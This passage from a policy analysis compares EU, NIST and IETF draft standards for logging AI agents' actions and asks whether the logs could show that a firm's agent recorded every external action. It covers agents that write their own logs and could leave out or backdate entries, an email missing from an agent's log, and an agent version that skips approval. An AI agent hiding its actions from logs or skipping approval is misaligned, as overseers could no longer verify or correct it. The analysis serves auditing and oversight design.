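The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed linking the delay to whether supporting measures were ready, but the final text has fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will therefore start even if the technical standards are late. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another proposed log format, still gives the date as August 2026, although the draft came out three weeks after the amendment took effect.

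### Standards for logging, documentation and evaluation

Two standards on logging are close to completion. Zhao reports that the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was "under approval" in late September 2026, and that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at the final-draft stage since August. Zhao could not read either draft, so it is unclear whether they will require logs to include details such as an email's recipient.

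A vendor may claim to follow these standards anyway. Sharif maps the Agent Audit Trail to both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970, titled "AI system logging", as a standard on life-cycle processes. A buyer should ask which version and clause the vendor claims to follow.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two related drafts in summer 2026, but neither sets rules for an agent's log. According to Zhao, AI 300-1 offers templates for documenting datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. Industry-specific versions may add fields but can't change the basic templates. The templates have no field for an approval step because it is part of the system around the model. A firm could therefore fill them in accurately without mentioning that version 2.4.2 of its agent skips approval for known addresses.

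AI 200-2, a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". That warning applies to the benchmark source where the order of an agent's capabilities gave away the answers. Zhao has asked NIST to have evaluation records specify exactly what was tested, and to add a question to the documentation templates about what decides whether an action proposed by the model takes effect.

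### What an Internet-Draft is worth

The most detailed proposals for agent records are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors can change or replace it at any time. The standard notice in each draft says to cite it only as "work in progress". A "MUST" in a draft binds only those who choose to follow that draft. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to work on it but may still rewrite any part. A vendor that follows a draft is therefore not complying with an IETF standard.

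The draft that replaced Kasselman's in September 2026 has at least reached a working group, WIMSE, which works on identities for software. The IETF lists it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, or AIMS. The July text of the earlier draft, published by the IETF (2026), requires each audit event to record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
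- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or corrective step, and its cause

Zhao's reading of AIMS suggests that it still includes these seven fields. The entry for the press email could contain all seven without the press address, because "send email" is enough to describe the action. The draft also requires logs of "authorization decisions", but it is somewhat unclear how many entries that means. If one token allows an agent to send 500 emails, the decision could be issuing the token or each use of it.

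The records must be tamper-evident, but the IETF text doesn't specify a method or require anyone outside the firm to hold a checkpoint. It also leaves the retention period to each deployment.

The rule that a local confirmation doesn't count as authorization is stricter. It would have stopped tx-23 if the agent had no grant to send email. A broad grant to send email would satisfy the draft but not P-7. The draft also says that mid-task approval may need more design work, because the protocol it suggests doesn't fit that situation well.

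### What each format records, and who writes it

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) and the two proposed log formats are individual drafts with no official standing. All three differ from AIMS and from one another in how much is recorded and who is trusted to record it.

| Draft | What it records | Details such as an email's recipient | Who writes it |
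|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, as of its July predecessor | Authorization decisions and later corrective steps | Not required | Not specified |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Tool calls, decisions, delegations and errors, in a hash chain | Only as a hash | The agent, or preferably a separate component |
| Conversation records (Birkholz and colleagues) | Messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning | In full | Any tool; naming it is optional |
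| Audit architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Interactions, actions, delegations and changes in permission | Missing from the sample record | Users' systems, agents and services, with a separate auditing service |

Sharif pays the most attention to when a record is written. For a high-risk system, a record of the authorization decision must exist before the agent sends a message or moves money, and a second record gives the outcome. If the agent crashes halfway through a payment, the auditor still has the first record. But an agent that writes its own log could add the first record later, so the auditor needs an outside timestamp or a separate recorder to confirm the order. Sharif recommends a separate recorder for agents with stronger identity checks, arguing that it has no incentive to omit anything, though that is doubtful if the same firm runs both the agent and the recorder.

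The hashes protect privacy but make an audit harder. Sharif requires one hash for all the parameters of a tool call. To confirm the recipient of an email, an auditor would need the complete original request, including the message text, to recompute the hash. If the gateway kept only the recipient and the attachment's hash, the auditor couldn't do this.

A firm can also erase a record's contents, for example after a privacy request, and leave a "tombstone" with the original record's hash so that verifiers accept the break in the chain. If the firm did this to the entry for the press email, an auditor would see that a tool call took place at that time but not where the email went.

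Conversation records avoid both problems by keeping the text, but this means storing confidential material. They also let an auditor compare the agent's stated reasoning with its actions. However, the format doesn't show when something has been left out, and a reader may not know which software produced the record.

Kühlewind and Birkholz are most concerned with actions that cross organizations. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The request went from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. If all three keep records that share an identifier, an auditor can look for where the request changed.

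The architecture requires an auditing service that is separate from the agent, but the draft is inconsistent about who writes the record of an action. One passage assigns the task to the agent, and another assigns it to the point where the action takes effect, which could be the mail gateway. The draft also lets the agent's host keep the records if it registers them with a transparency service such as SCITT's, but registration wouldn't reveal an email that the host never recorded.

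### Testing "every external action is logged"

Suppose the firm makes this claim about March, when the mail gateway logged a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. The table shows how much each law or draft standard would help an auditor check the claim.

| Text | What an auditor could decide | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Whether the system can automatically record relevant events | Whether it logged every action, which the Act doesn't require |
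| NIST AI 300-1 | Which model and datasets the firm documented | What the agent did |
| AIMS | Which entries match the gateway's, if both logs have the linking identifier | Which email an entry describes, if the identifier is missing |
| Agent Audit Trail | Whether anyone changed the entries, given an outside checkpoint | Whether the agent left out an email, if it writes its own log |
| Conversation records | Which emails match, by recipient and attachment | Whether the agent sent the fourth email |
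| Audit architecture | Whether the agent's records agree with the services' records | What happened at a service that keeps no records |

The audit architecture is the most likely to show who sent the fourth email, because under it services are supposed to record the requests they receive. With Sharif's format, the gateway itself could write the log. That log would contain all four emails, but the auditor would have no second log to compare it with.

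None of these texts is enough to support the claim, because none requires the firm to show that every email must pass through the gateway.

### Three recurring gaps

Zhao proposes additions to current guidance that would make more claims checkable.

AIMS could add a requirement to record the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. In its list of the main risks for agents, the security organization OWASP already asks developers to log these details. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the authorized request, and a second record tied to the request that went out. If somebody changed the recipient in between, the two records wouldn't match. An auditor would still need a copy of the request to learn who the recipient was.

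Current laws and draft standards don't require a second party to record an agent's actions. Guidance could recommend that each firm name a party the agent doesn't control, such as a gateway, to record every type of consequential action, and that the firm regularly compare the two sets of records. A second set is needed because Zhao proved that an audited party's records alone can't support a claim when that party might have left out a violation. Kühlewind and Birkholz come closest to requiring a second set of records, but they admit that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

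**No versioned description of controls**

To know whether an approval step was on when an agent sent an email, an auditor needs the version of the settings in force at the time. Sharif requires the agent's version and recommends a hash of its configuration at the start of each session. The hash would show that the configuration had changed, but the auditor could tell what changed only if the firm had kept the old settings. According to Birkholz and colleagues, an existing technical specification, ETSI TS 104 223, calls for a log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration. An approval step outside the model might not count as model configuration, so a template for describing whole systems would still be useful.

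### The case for leaving choices to each deployment

AIMS leaves the format of policies and the criteria for compliance to each deployment because, according to the IETF, they depend on local risks, regulations and ways of working. A payment agent's log needs the amount and the payee, while a calendar agent's needs the time and the guests. A single list of fields covering both would make firms collect personal data they don't need and would soon be out of date. A second writer might also not be worthwhile for an agent that only books meeting rooms.

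Existing systems also differ in how they grant agents access. When Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed a working group on agent auditing in May 2026, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked in reply about delegation chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. A standard that required OAuth grants would leave out many services that agents already use.

These are good reasons not to prescribe the same log for every agent, but they don't justify letting firms keep their choices private. A firm that chooses its own fields can leave out ones that might embarrass it, and a buyer can't easily compare two vendors whose logs cover different things. A standard for agents could let each firm choose its policy and fields, as with an accountant's criteria, provided the firm publishes them and either names the second writer or states that there isn't one.
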